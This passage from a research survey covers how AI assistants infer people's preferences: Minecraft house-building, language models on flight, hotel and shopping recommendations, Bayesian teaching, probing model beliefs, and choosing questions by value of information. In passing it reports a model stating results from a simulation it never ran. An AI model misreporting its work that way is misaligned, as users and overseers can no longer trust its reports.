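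Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with PPO and with two methods modelled on how developers train commercial assistants. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a player's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The "fine-tuned" assistant started from the pretrained one and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. The table shows results with simulated players and counts only actions that place or break blocks. The players in the second group of tests are more thorough, so they use more actions.

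| Assistant | Player's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *First simulated player* | | |
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |
| *Second simulated player* | | |
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO had to use the same noisy reward to learn both to predict the house and to help build it. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. According to the published settings, PPO also trained on fewer simulated steps than AssistanceZero (about 4.9 million versus about 8.2 million), so the comparison was not quite equal.

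Better evidence that inference matters comes from a version of AssistanceZero without the part of the network that remembers earlier moves. This version made no net contribution to building the house, and the player needed 192 actions, compared with 154 with the full version in that set of tests.

Sixteen real players then built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

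### How much human data the assistant used

The assistant had never played with these players, but it had practised for millions of steps with a simulated player built from human data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded only 18 games by five people, half played alone and half with the expert helper. They took the target houses from a dataset of houses that people had built in an earlier study, and the assistant learned from these what houses usually look like.

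AssistanceZero used the same recordings and houses as the pretrained and fine-tuned assistants, so its advantage came from turning a little human data into a lot of practice, not from having more data. This requires a known way to score the result, as self-play in Go does, and also a good enough model of the person. Both were available here, but some tasks have no known scoring formula, such as booking a flight that a traveller likes.

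The comparison leaves out RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply because an annotator cannot easily say whether a single step to the left was helpful. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine of the expert helper's games to imitate. The experiment therefore shows what an assistance game can do with little human data, but it does not test other methods with a lot of data.

The choice of simulated player also mattered. The researchers tried eight. Two were trained by reinforcement learning only to finish the house, and they completed at least 96% of it in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with these two did worst. A network that only imitated the recordings predicted individual moves well, but its small errors accumulated, and it completed 17% in five minutes. The best simulated player for training assistants completed 44%, by searching for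 moves that made progress while staying close to the imitation network's predictions of what a person would do.

This result is some of the best evidence for combining the approaches. Assuming that people pursue goals compensated for having data from only 18 games, and that data corrected the further assumption that people pursue their goals efficiently.

### Robots and people in 2026

The robot-building study by Mangalindan and colleagues shows that practice with an artificial partner can transfer badly to people. Besides the two language-model systems described earlier, they tested a robot trained by reinforcement learning with another learning program as its partner. In simulation, two such programs finished the structure in all ten attempts, in five steps on average. When people worked with the robot, only one of five participants finished, and the other four gave up in frustration after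 eight to fourteen steps.

Average trust scores fell from 68.6 before the experiment to 57.1 after people worked with the reinforcement learning robot. They rose to 84.9 with the language-model system that inferred the person's goal and to 81.1 with the same system without that inference. Explicit theory of mind therefore accounts for only a small part of the advantage over the reinforcement learning robot. The rest may come from the language model's general knowledge or its ability to talk.

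*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot can learn faster by also watching what its partner does. The robot passes ingredients to a person making pizza. The person can press a button to approve or reject the robot's actions, but their own actions are also evidence of what they want. Someone who puts cheese on before sauce probably wants the robot to pass the cheese first. The robot uses the softmax rule to interpret both kinds of evidence.

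In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 with buttons and actions combined, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. With 21 real people making three pizzas each, the errors were 0.85, 1.01 and 0.91, respectively. The combination again had the lowest error, but the overall difference between methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). When the researchers checked what the robot would do with its estimates, actions alone did slightly better than the combination, with 33% of the robot's moves conflicting with the person's preferences, compared with 36% for the combination and 47% for buttons alone.

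The errors are larger with real people partly because there were fewer pizzas to learn from. The simulated people also chose actions by the softmax rule, which real people do not follow.

### Helping without working out the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an assistant should increase a person's ability to control their surroundings, or empowerment, instead of inferring their preferences. This could help when there are too many possible goals to consider, or when the person's real goal is not among the goals the assistant considers.

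*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) presents a version that works in more complex environments. It measures how much information a person's current action gives about the outcome. Suppose someone can press a left or right button, but a box blocks the left door, so both buttons lead to the same room. The action carries no information about the outcome. If the assistant moves the box and the person uses each button half the time, the action carries one bit. The assistant gets a higher reward for moving the box, without needing to know which room the person prefers.

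The researchers tested their method, ESR, in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate people took the place of the human player. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Assistant that infers the human's reward | Assistant that moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
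| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

These results show that trying and failing to infer what someone wants can be worse than not trying. They are weaker evidence against inference in general, because this reward-inference method did barely better than random movement in one kitchen, about the same in another and much worse in the third. A useful comparison would need a method that had learned something about the human's goal.

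ESR also needs data, because it learns by trial and error alongside the person. This is easy with a simulated cook but becomes tiresome for a real one. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over every state of the world, whereas the other approaches reduce the data they need by using the fact that people want some things much more often than others.

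Keeping someone's options open can also conflict with what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised the couple's options might discourage them from having the child. Many tasks also require the assistant to give up options. To book a flight, for example, it has to choose one.

### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

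None of these experiments settles how much data a model of the person saves, because the methods also differed in other ways. The clearest difference is in the information they started with. The theory-of-mind driver was given the correct list of five concerns, while the alternative was a three-layer network trained only on data from a lone car. A fairer comparison today would use a network trained on the behaviour of many people, such as a language model, Centaur or one of the shared-score models from the previous section. If researchers give one method a list of what people care about, they should give the other the same list as an input.

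Both methods should also learn from the same recordings, including some of unusual manoeuvres, so that researchers do not mistake a failure to explore for a failure to predict. Both should use the same planner, one that looks far enough ahead that wrong predictions cannot help by accident. Researchers should score the predictions separately from the reward.

Researchers should test both systems with real people who are new to them, and count these people's interactions separately from the recordings and simulated practice used beforehand. They should also compare the systems at several amounts of data, since the first driving study found that the ranking could reverse after 500 or 900 samples. Timing also matters within a task. *MindZero* (2026) tests assistants that help someone assemble coloured blocks. It notes that an assistant that infers the goal late can help only a little, while one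 that commits early to a wrong goal may have to undo its work, so it measures how much sooner the person finishes.

The Minecraft game would suit such a test because researchers know exactly which house each player is trying to build, and Laidlaw and colleagues have released their code. The main thing missing is a competing system trained on thousands of real players' games instead of 18.

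## What language models infer from a few observed choices

The neural network in the driving study had learned only from recordings of a lone car. A language model has learned from the writing of a huge number of people, so supporters of large datasets can argue that it needs no separate theory of how a person decides. If so, it should be able to predict a stranger's next choice from a few earlier ones in its prompt.

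### Five rounds with a simulated traveller

Qiu and colleagues tested this with the flight task. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller chose. After each round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. They compared language models with human volunteers and with the exact Bayesian assistant, which reached 81% accuracy even though five three-way choices can distinguish at most 243 of the 624 possible travellers. In model names, "9B" means 9 billion parameters.

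| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human volunteers | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the language models barely improved after the first round. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, but after five rounds it was only as accurate as the exact assistant was after one. The researchers tried several remedies on Gemma 2 9B, including asking it to reason step by step, giving it numbers instead of descriptions, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds. None raised its accuracy above 39%.

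Some of the models' errors came from failing to use what they had inferred about the traveller. When the researchers asked Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how much the traveller cared about each feature, and had ordinary code pick the flight from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48% for Gemma and from 51% to 57% for Gemini. The researchers also gave Gemma the exact assistant's conclusions about the traveller, and it still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time.

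The simulated travellers also had unusual tastes. Because all 624 combinations of weights were equally likely, 40% of the travellers preferred higher prices, and only about one in five had no preference for expensive, long or indirect flights. Knowing what ordinary people want is little help in predicting such travellers' choices and can mislead. Gemma was less accurate for travellers whose tastes differed more from its initial assumptions.

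The 720 human volunteers had the same limitation. One traveller they advised cared a lot about leaving early and not at all about price, but 60% of the volunteers recommended a $280 flight at 10 p.m. over a $370 flight at 6 a.m.

But the odd population does not explain why the models failed to learn, since each choice was evidence against their assumptions. In one example, Gemma kept assigning high probability to preferences that the traveller's choices had already ruled out.

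### Why educated guesses teach better than answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further on transcripts of the flight task, making two versions of each. One version learned from transcripts in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller went on to choose. The other learned from transcripts of the exact Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Each set contained 6,240 conversations, ten with each possible traveller.

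Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses, which the researchers call Bayesian teaching, worked better than training on correct answers. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B was right 76% of the time when trained on the assistant's guesses and 61% when trained on correct answers. The figures were 75% and 62% for Llama 3 8B, and 68% and 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A model can learn better from the exact assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, than from correct answers. Suppose that, among travellers whose preferences fit the choices so far, 50% would take flight A next, 30% flight B and 20% flight C. The best recommendation is A, and the exact assistant would normally make it every time. In the transcripts with correct answers, the assistant recommends A half the time and B or C the other half, although nothing in the conversation shows which is correct. A model trained on these transcripts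 sees conflicting answers for the same evidence, so it needs many examples to learn that A is the best guess.

With unlimited data, the two methods should lead to much the same behaviour, because the Bayesian way of predicting the traveller's choice is the most accurate. Training on the guesses just teaches it with less noise. Less noise may not be the whole explanation, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more conversations.

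The researchers did rule out two other explanations. The first is that any mistakes help, by keeping the model from memorising its examples. When they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The second is that the teacher had an unfair advantage because it started with all travellers equally likely, as in the test. A teacher that started with Gemma's own biased expectations still brought it to 71%, and one with the opposite biases brought it to 66%, both better than training on correct answers.

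The models learned more than a fixed habit. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about a traveller than a choice between flights that differ in everything. The tuned versions of Gemma did better when the choices they saw were more revealing, while the original did not. Adding the teacher's estimate of the traveller's preferences to the training data raised Gemma's accuracy slightly, to 78%.

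### From flights to hotels and shopping

The training conversations covered all 624 travellers in the test, though with different flights, so tests on other tasks are better evidence that the models learned a general skill.

In the first, the models recommended hotels described by distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities. The second used real products from 100 categories of an online shop. Each simulated shopper had goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL, and the model had to infer them from choices between products described in ordinary text. Writing an exact Bayesian assistant for this task would be very hard, because the possible goals are too numerous and too loosely defined. Qiu and colleagues instead used a model trained directly on shopping conversations as the standard. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B after five rounds:

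| Task | Original model | Trained on correct flights | Trained on Bayesian guesses about flights | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (exact assistant) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (exact assistant) |
| Shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (trained on shopping) |

The shopping result is the most important of these for assistants, since most real tasks are also too messy to model by hand. It suggests that developers can teach a model to infer preferences on a small artificial problem where the right calculation is known, and then use the model on tasks where nobody can write the calculation down.

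The skill that carried over from flights to shopping may partly have been something simpler than Bayes' rule, such as using feedback from earlier in the conversation. Training on correct flights raised Qwen 2.5 7B's shopping accuracy from 43% to 66%, and training on Bayesian guesses raised it to 69%. The difference between the two kinds of training was not statistically significant for Qwen, but it was for Gemma and Llama.

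### Five hundred real travellers

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as travellers. Each person rated their preferences for the four features on a scale from 1 to 5, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds.

The original models did surprisingly well with these people from the start, because most people want similar things, such as cheap flights. On simulated travellers with the tastes that the participants reported, the original Gemma was right about 60% of the time, far above its 37% across all 624 simulated travellers. But the original models did not improve as they saw more of a person's choices. The tuned models did, and those trained on Bayesian guesses stayed ahead of those trained on correct answers, though they beat the original models only in some model families. In the others, knowing what most people like helped about as much as learning from four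 choices.

The models trained on the exact Bayesian assistant's guesses also outperformed it. That assistant permanently rules out any preference that conflicts with a single choice, but people chose the flight that matched their own ratings only 60% of the time. If each choice independently had a 60% chance of matching a person's stated preference, the assistant would still be considering that preference after four choices only 13% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some people were much more consistent than others.

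In experiments with simulated travellers, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the exact assistant's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% when one of the traveller's choices was random, and to 42% when three were. Qiu and colleagues found that the tuned Gemma was more robust than the exact assistant when between 10% and 60% of choices went against the simulated traveller's preferences.

The Bayesian assistant used an unusually brittle choice model, in which a surprising choice could eliminate a preference instead of making it less likely, as the softmax rule would. Comparisons with this assistant therefore don't show that language models are better than Bayesian inference at learning about real people. Arcanjo and colleagues tested a Bayesian learner that did use the softmax rule on real people's choices, and their language model never significantly beat it. But that language model had no special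 training for the task and ran with its reasoning mode switched off. Neither study compared a model trained by Bayesian teaching with a Bayesian learner that allows for mistakes.

The 60% figure may also make people look more erratic than they are, because some of the mismatch may come from the questionnaire. Someone who cares a great deal about price, but only above $300, cannot express this with one rating from 1 to 5. Among participants whose choices matched their ratings in at least four of the five rounds, every method predicted better, and the tuned Gemma's lead over the original grew.

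### What the flight results mean for each position

The results are encouraging for researchers who want to model the mind, though in an unexpected way. The Bayesian model made it possible to measure how much information the choices contained, and it was the best available teacher, but it did less well as the assistant itself when people did not behave as it assumed. An explicit model of the person may therefore be most useful during training, where developers can check its assumptions against simulated people before anyone relies on it. However, the experiment tested only a limited version of the idea, because the Bayesian assistant did not represent what the traveller believed or planned.

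Training on text had given the language models good knowledge of the average traveller but little ability to learn about a particular one. Adding that ability took about an hour of training per model on four graphics processors and required no human judgements. This supports the use of general-purpose networks, which learned the method quickly and applied it to shopping. But it also counts against the view that enough text makes explicit models of people unnecessary, because the networks learned the method from such a model.

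The results favor the third approach, learning from many people before adapting to one, although it was not tested. The original language models had useful expectations about people but did not update them. The exact assistant updated correctly, but its starting assumption was that a traveller was as likely to want an expensive flight as a cheap one. A hierarchical model fitted to some of the 500 participants would have had both sensible expectations and a way to revise them, and it would be the natural comparison for the tuned models.

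### Whether the tuned models hold beliefs about the traveller

A model could imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without representing the traveller's preferences. This matters to developers, who want to read what an assistant has concluded about a user and correct it if necessary. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore examined the internals of the models from the flight study, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They set four requirements, each harder to meet than the last. The model should act like a Bayesian, represent the right beliefs, use those beliefs, and turn them into a recommendation in the right way.

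Gemma met the first requirement fairly well. After Bayesian teaching, it made the same recommendation as the exact assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% after training on correct answers. Reordering the traveller's earlier choices had no significant effect on its accuracy, as Bayes' rule requires. Even when Gemma disagreed with the exact assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and only 17% to the last.

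To look for beliefs, the researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. From about the 15th of Gemma's 42 layers onwards, the probes could partly recover how much the traveller cared about each feature. On the original model, they did little better than treating every possible weight as equally likely, which would give a KL divergence of about 0.66 from the exact assistant's beliefs. The divergence fell to 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and to 0.40 after training on correct answers.

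Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so the researchers next tried changing Gemma's belief about the traveller. They averaged Gemma's internal activity over 500 conversations in which the traveller clearly had a certain taste, such as liking long flights, and blended this average into its activity during a conversation with a different traveller. If Gemma's recommendation depends on this belief, it should change whenever the exact assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same.

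The score for this test averages the two kinds of case, so a model that never changed its recommendation would get 50%. Gemma scored 77% after Bayesian teaching and barely above 50% after training on correct answers. Random edits of the same strength had almost no effect. When the edit failed on the Bayesian-taught model, the model had usually kept its old recommendation. When it did switch, it picked the right flight about 84% of the time.

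To test the last requirement, the researchers used ordinary code to choose the flight based on the beliefs that the probes had recovered. If Gemma were making poor use of these beliefs, the code should do much better than Gemma. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, the code agreed with the exact assistant 86% of the time, only two points more than the model itself. For the model trained on correct answers, the code did nine points better than the model. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to have improved both Gemma's beliefs and how it used them. Moving the better beliefs into the model trained on correct answers supports this, since it raised that model's score on the editing test from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%.

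These findings only partly extend to other models. The edits had a smaller effect on Llama 3.1 8B and almost none on Qwen 2.5 7B, although Qwen had also become much better at recommending flights. Letting code use Qwen's recovered beliefs helped by seven points after Bayesian teaching and six after training on correct answers, so Qwen did not show the pattern seen in Gemma.

Even in Gemma, the belief isn't held in a single place where a developer could look it up or correct it. Editing one layer at one word did nothing, and the researchers had to change eight layers across 33 tokens (words or parts of words). They also restricted which parts of the conversation Gemma could use. When each round could pass only an updated impression to the next, agreement with the exact assistant dropped from 84% to 56%. When Gemma could use all the earlier choices at the end, agreement dropped only to 68%.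 Gemma probably works out the traveller's tastes again from the whole conversation rather than keeping a running estimate.

### Newer models

All the models in the two flight studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Qiu and colleagues left open whether Bayesian teaching would help models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody appears to have published flight test results for current models of this kind, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

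In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify one of eight invented proteins from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior probability of each protein and the information needed to calculate how likely each protein was to produce each result. With reasoning off, even models released in 2026 updated badly, and their final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning on, they calculated the probabilities almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian.

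In a harder version, where the probabilities have no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but reported results from a simulation it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

The flight task would be a similar calculation if the prompt listed the four features, the five permitted weights and the rule by which travellers choose. A current reasoning model could then probably match the exact assistant, especially if it used code to score the 624 candidates, which would avoid the arithmetic that earlier models failed at. With a real person, the model would also have to work out what they might care about and how reliably they choose.

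Filbry and colleagues came closer to this with Twenty Questions, in which the models had to judge for themselves how well each animal fitted each answer. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, consistency here means agreement with the model's own judgements, so a model that is wrong about animals, or about travellers, could pass.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found a larger gap when a model has to infer what another player is thinking. GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs that tried to predict its next move. Telling it what the opponent believed raised the share of its decisions that were the best available from 67% to 96%. The newer model was much better at using such information than Gemma 2, which had gained almost nothing from being told a traveller's preferences.

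But when GPT-5.4 had to estimate the opponent's belief from the moves so far, it was less accurate than always answering 50%. The game is harder than serving a traveller in one way, because the opponent's beliefs keep changing in response to the player, while a traveller's tastes may stay the same for months. The tests were also small, with 54 decisions in the first and 24 short matches in the second.

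Model size seems to help too. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on conversations in which evidence arrives gradually, including one task where the model also has to account for the user's persona. Larger models updated their beliefs better and occasionally matched the exact Bayesian answer. This fits the flight results, where Llama 3 70B learned much more than the 8B version.

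### Theory-of-mind benchmarks

Developers might hope to choose a model by its score on theory-of-mind benchmarks instead of running such experiments. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can infer what a character in a story believes, wants or will do next. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) tested many models on five of them. GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% when asked directly. Their method, which has the model record what each character has seen, believes and wants before answering, raised that average by 23 points. Claude Opus reached 95.9% with the same method.

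These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would learn a stranger's tastes. In a typical question, the model reads a complete story and predicts where someone will look for an object that has been moved. It can answer from what the character saw, without considering the character's lasting preferences. GPT-5.4 scored only 48.7% when asked directly on MMToM-QA, the apartment questions used to test LAIP, which include inferring what a person is looking for. It scored 86.9% on BigToM, another of the five benchmarks, so an average across several tests can hide a weakness in the skill an assistant needs. To find out whether the benchmarks predict that skill, researchers would have to run the same models on the stories and on a task like the flight test, then check whether the rankings agree.

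## Asking people: descriptions in words and well-chosen questions

The learners in the flight test saw only which of three flights a traveller took, but real users can also say what they want. Someone who types "I get airsick, so as few take-offs as possible" has told an assistant something that five choices might leave unclear. So when a system learns a person's tastes from a few interactions, it may succeed because it has more informative evidence, not because it models how people think.

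### What a sentence adds to a click

The usual way to learn tastes from clicks and purchases is collaborative filtering. *A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)* (2026) explains that this method assumes people who have interacted with similar items in the past probably have similar preferences. If two readers have bought the same five crime novels, it recommends to each the books that only the other has bought. It doesn't need any information about what the books contain. But it depends on past interactions, so it has little data to use for a new reader.

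Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared three records of people's preferences: a table of the items each user had interacted with, a free-form text profile, and a short table of features that a language model extracted from the profile. Predictions from text were substantially better than those from collaborative filtering when users had little history, and remained competitive as histories grew.

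Their explanation is that people form preferences over the features of items, not the items themselves. A click on a Norwegian detective novel could mean that the reader likes detectives, Norway, short books or the cover. The statement "I like slow detective stories but can't stand cliffhangers" rules out most of these possibilities and applies to thousands of books the reader has never seen.

The short table of features, which a user could read and correct, kept most of the predictive information in the text. However, the best predictions came from simple combinations of all three records. Interactions must therefore contain information that the descriptions leave out, perhaps about tastes that people have never noticed or don't think to mention.

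*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that collected both kinds of evidence from the same people. The 153 participants described the films they liked, named five favourites, and then rated 40 films, half of them chosen at random. The prompt for a language model with 62 billion parameters contained a participant's description or list of favourites, along with examples from three other people. The model ranked the films by how likely each title was to come next in the text. The table gives the scores for these rankings, where 1 is a perfect top ten.

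| Method | Evidence from the user | Randomly chosen films | Films the user had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Most popular first | None | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Collaborative filtering (EASE) | Five films | 0.592 | 0.559 |
| Collaborative filtering (matrix factorisation) | Five films | 0.644 | 0.573 |
| Language model | Five films | 0.636 | 0.572 |
| Language model | Description | 0.650 | 0.571 |
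| Language model | Both | 0.640 | 0.570 |

The description worked about as well as the five films and took less effort. People spent a median of 67 seconds describing what they liked and 174 seconds choosing their favourites. Adding what they disliked made no meaningful difference. Combining the description with the films made no meaningful difference either, although it did in the later study by Cruz and colleagues.

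None of the methods learned very much about the individual. On unseen films, the best score in the table is only 0.039 above the score for listing the most popular films first, and the 95% margins of error are nearly as large as that gap. This may be partly because the descriptions were too general. One person wrote little more than that comedies made them happy and were fun to watch with family and friends, which is true of many people.

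The descriptions were also compared with another rich signal, which may explain why they had no clear advantage here. The participants could pick their favourites from 10,000 films, and by the counting argument used for flights, a set of five can carry up to about 60 bits. A click carries far less, because the user chooses only from what is on the page.

Language models do not always compete well with traditional recommenders. In *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on predicting ratings from people's past behaviour. Without training on the task, the models did worse than recommenders that had access to interaction data.

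Text seems to help most where interactions are scarce. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) studied people's likes on a website for sharing AI models. For items with only one to four likes in the training data, adding descriptions and information about related items raised the share of later likes that appeared in the top ten recommendations from 0.6% to 3.4%. The share fell slightly for the most popular items, and the benefit was smaller for more active users. *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025), which ran tests on eight datasets, also found that one language-model method had particular advantages for new users and sparse data. The case for using text is weaker when data is plentiful, and *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?* (2026) cites evidence that text does not consistently beat well-tuned collaborative filtering.

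These results support the view that a richer signal can replace much of the data needed from each person. None of the systems represented the user's beliefs or plans. But a language model can use the sentence about cliffhangers only because it was trained on a great deal of text about books, so learning from a short description still relies on a very large amount of population data.

### What a request reveals about the next one

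An assistant can also learn from remarks that aren't meant to describe preferences. Suppose a traveller looking at three flights says "the JetBlue one", and the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive. The choice alone could mean that the traveller likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights. But the traveller could have said "the expensive one" and didn't, which suggests that the airline matters more.

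*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* turns this into a calculation. It assumes that a speaker wants to get the right flight booked now and also to help the assistant choose well later:

P(words | preference) = α × P(words, if chosen to get this flight) + (1 − α) × P(words, if chosen to describe the preference)

The number α measures how short-sighted the speaker is. At α = 1, the speaker cares only about the current booking, so their words reveal only which flight they want.

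For example, a traveller might be equally likely to prefer JetBlue or expensive flights. Either phrase would get the flight booked, so a speaker with only that aim might use each half the time. A speaker describing their preference might say "the JetBlue one" 90% of the time if they like JetBlue and 10% of the time if they like expensive flights. With α at 0.5, a traveller who likes JetBlue says "the JetBlue one" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and one who likes expensive flights says it with probability 0.3. Hearing the phrase raises the probability that the traveller likes JetBlue from 50% to 70%. It would stay at 50% if α were 1 and rise to 90% if α were 0.

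To collect real language, the researchers paired online workers to play a flight-booking game. One player received a secret set of weights on eight flight features and told the other which flight to book. Over six rounds, the second player could guess the preferred flight or ask for another hint. Both earned points for correct guesses, so the first player had reason to give hints that would still be useful in later rounds. The workers played 813 games and wrote 2,568 messages, ranging from "i like the flight that is $64" to attempts to list every preference.

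The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the messages only as descriptions of a flight. Both kinds of model received the same messages, so the improvement came from modeling why the speaker chose those words.

The advantage may be smaller with ordinary customers. The players knew their exact preferences because the researchers had supplied them, and the test used the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the pairs had communicated best. Even players who tried to describe everything left their trade-offs unclear. An assistant cannot tell from "Cheap, and not many stops" how much to pay to avoid a stop.

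A language model can fill in such numbers with its own estimates. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) had people describe their tastes in roles they might be assigned, and a language model converted the descriptions into numerical utilities. The researchers used these utilities in procedures for allocating the roles, including some that are rarely used in practice because they require preferences that people find tedious to supply. But if the description leaves an important trade-off unclear, the assistant can ask about it.

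### Choosing the next question

A well-chosen question can reveal more than a remark the person happens to make. The standard method starts with the posterior over what the person might want. For each possible question, the system computes how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the posterior. It then asks the question that would reduce uncertainty the most on average, updates the posterior with the person's answer, and repeats.

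Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a traveller wants the cheapest flight and a 30% chance that they want the fastest. Its uncertainty is then 0.88 bits. It can ask which matters more, and people answer this question correctly 90% of the time. The answer will be "cheap" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. That answer would raise the probability that the traveller wants the cheapest flight to 95%, while "fast" would raise the probability that they want the fastest to 79%. On average, 0.43 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the question is expected to remove about 0.46 bits.

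The assistant also assigns equal probability to the traveller preferring a window seat and preferring an aisle seat. If people always answer correctly, asking which they prefer removes one bit of uncertainty. A system designed only to reduce its uncertainty would ask about the seat first, although the flight matters much more.

The value of information corrects this by measuring how much an answer would improve the final decision. Suppose the right flight is worth 10 points to the traveller, the wrong one 4, and the right seat 1. Without asking, the assistant would book the cheap flight, worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 points on average. After asking, it would book the right flight 90% of the time, for an average of 9.4. The question about flights is worth the difference, 1.2 points. The question about seats is worth only 0.5, because a guess would be right half the time. If answering a question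 takes time and patience that the traveller values at 0.6 points, the assistant should ask about the flight and guess the seat.

| Question | Expected reduction in uncertainty | Value of information | Ask at a cost of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap or fast? | 0.46 bits | 1.2 | Yes |
| Window or aisle? | 1 bit | 0.5 | No |
| A second question about the flight, after "cheap" | 0.11 bits | 0 | No |
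| A second question about the flight, after "fast" | 0.36 bits | 0.64 | Yes |

The last two rows show when to stop asking. They assume that the second question is as reliable as the first and that errors in the two answers are independent. After the answer "cheap", a second question would still reduce the uncertainty, but it has no value because the assistant would book the cheap flight whatever the answer. After "fast", a contrary answer would change the booking, so the second question is barely worth asking.

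A system that looks only one question ahead can also stop asking too early. Two questions may be valuable together even if neither helps alone, as would happen here if it took two answers of "fast" to overturn one of "cheap".

### From fixed lists to conversation

Classical methods for choosing questions need a list of the features that might matter, which is hard to write for most real tasks. GATE, a 2023 method, avoided the list by letting a language model question the user in open-ended conversation. According to the summary in *Eliciting Human Preferences with LLMs*, systems built this way gave more informative and accurate responses than systems working from prompts users wrote themselves. However, the language model decided what to ask without calculating what it would learn.

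*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) presents OPEN, a method in which a language model proposes the relevant features, a Bayesian calculation chooses the most informative comparison, and the language model turns that comparison into a question in ordinary words. In user studies, OPEN did better than language models or Bayesian methods alone.

PEBOL, from *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), instead keeps a probability distribution over how much the user likes each item and updates it by checking whether the user's words fit the item's description. After ten turns, its recommendations scored up to 131% higher than those from GPT-3.5 managing the whole conversation.

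More recent work also accounts for the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models carry out the calculation in the table. The model generates several possible questions, estimates the probability of each possible intention, and predicts how a user with each intention would answer. It then re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer. If no question is worth the burden of asking it, the model acts.

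They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping online. In the flight task, the assistant could also question the traveller after the usual five rounds of choices. In the shopping task, they deleted details from requests, so "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

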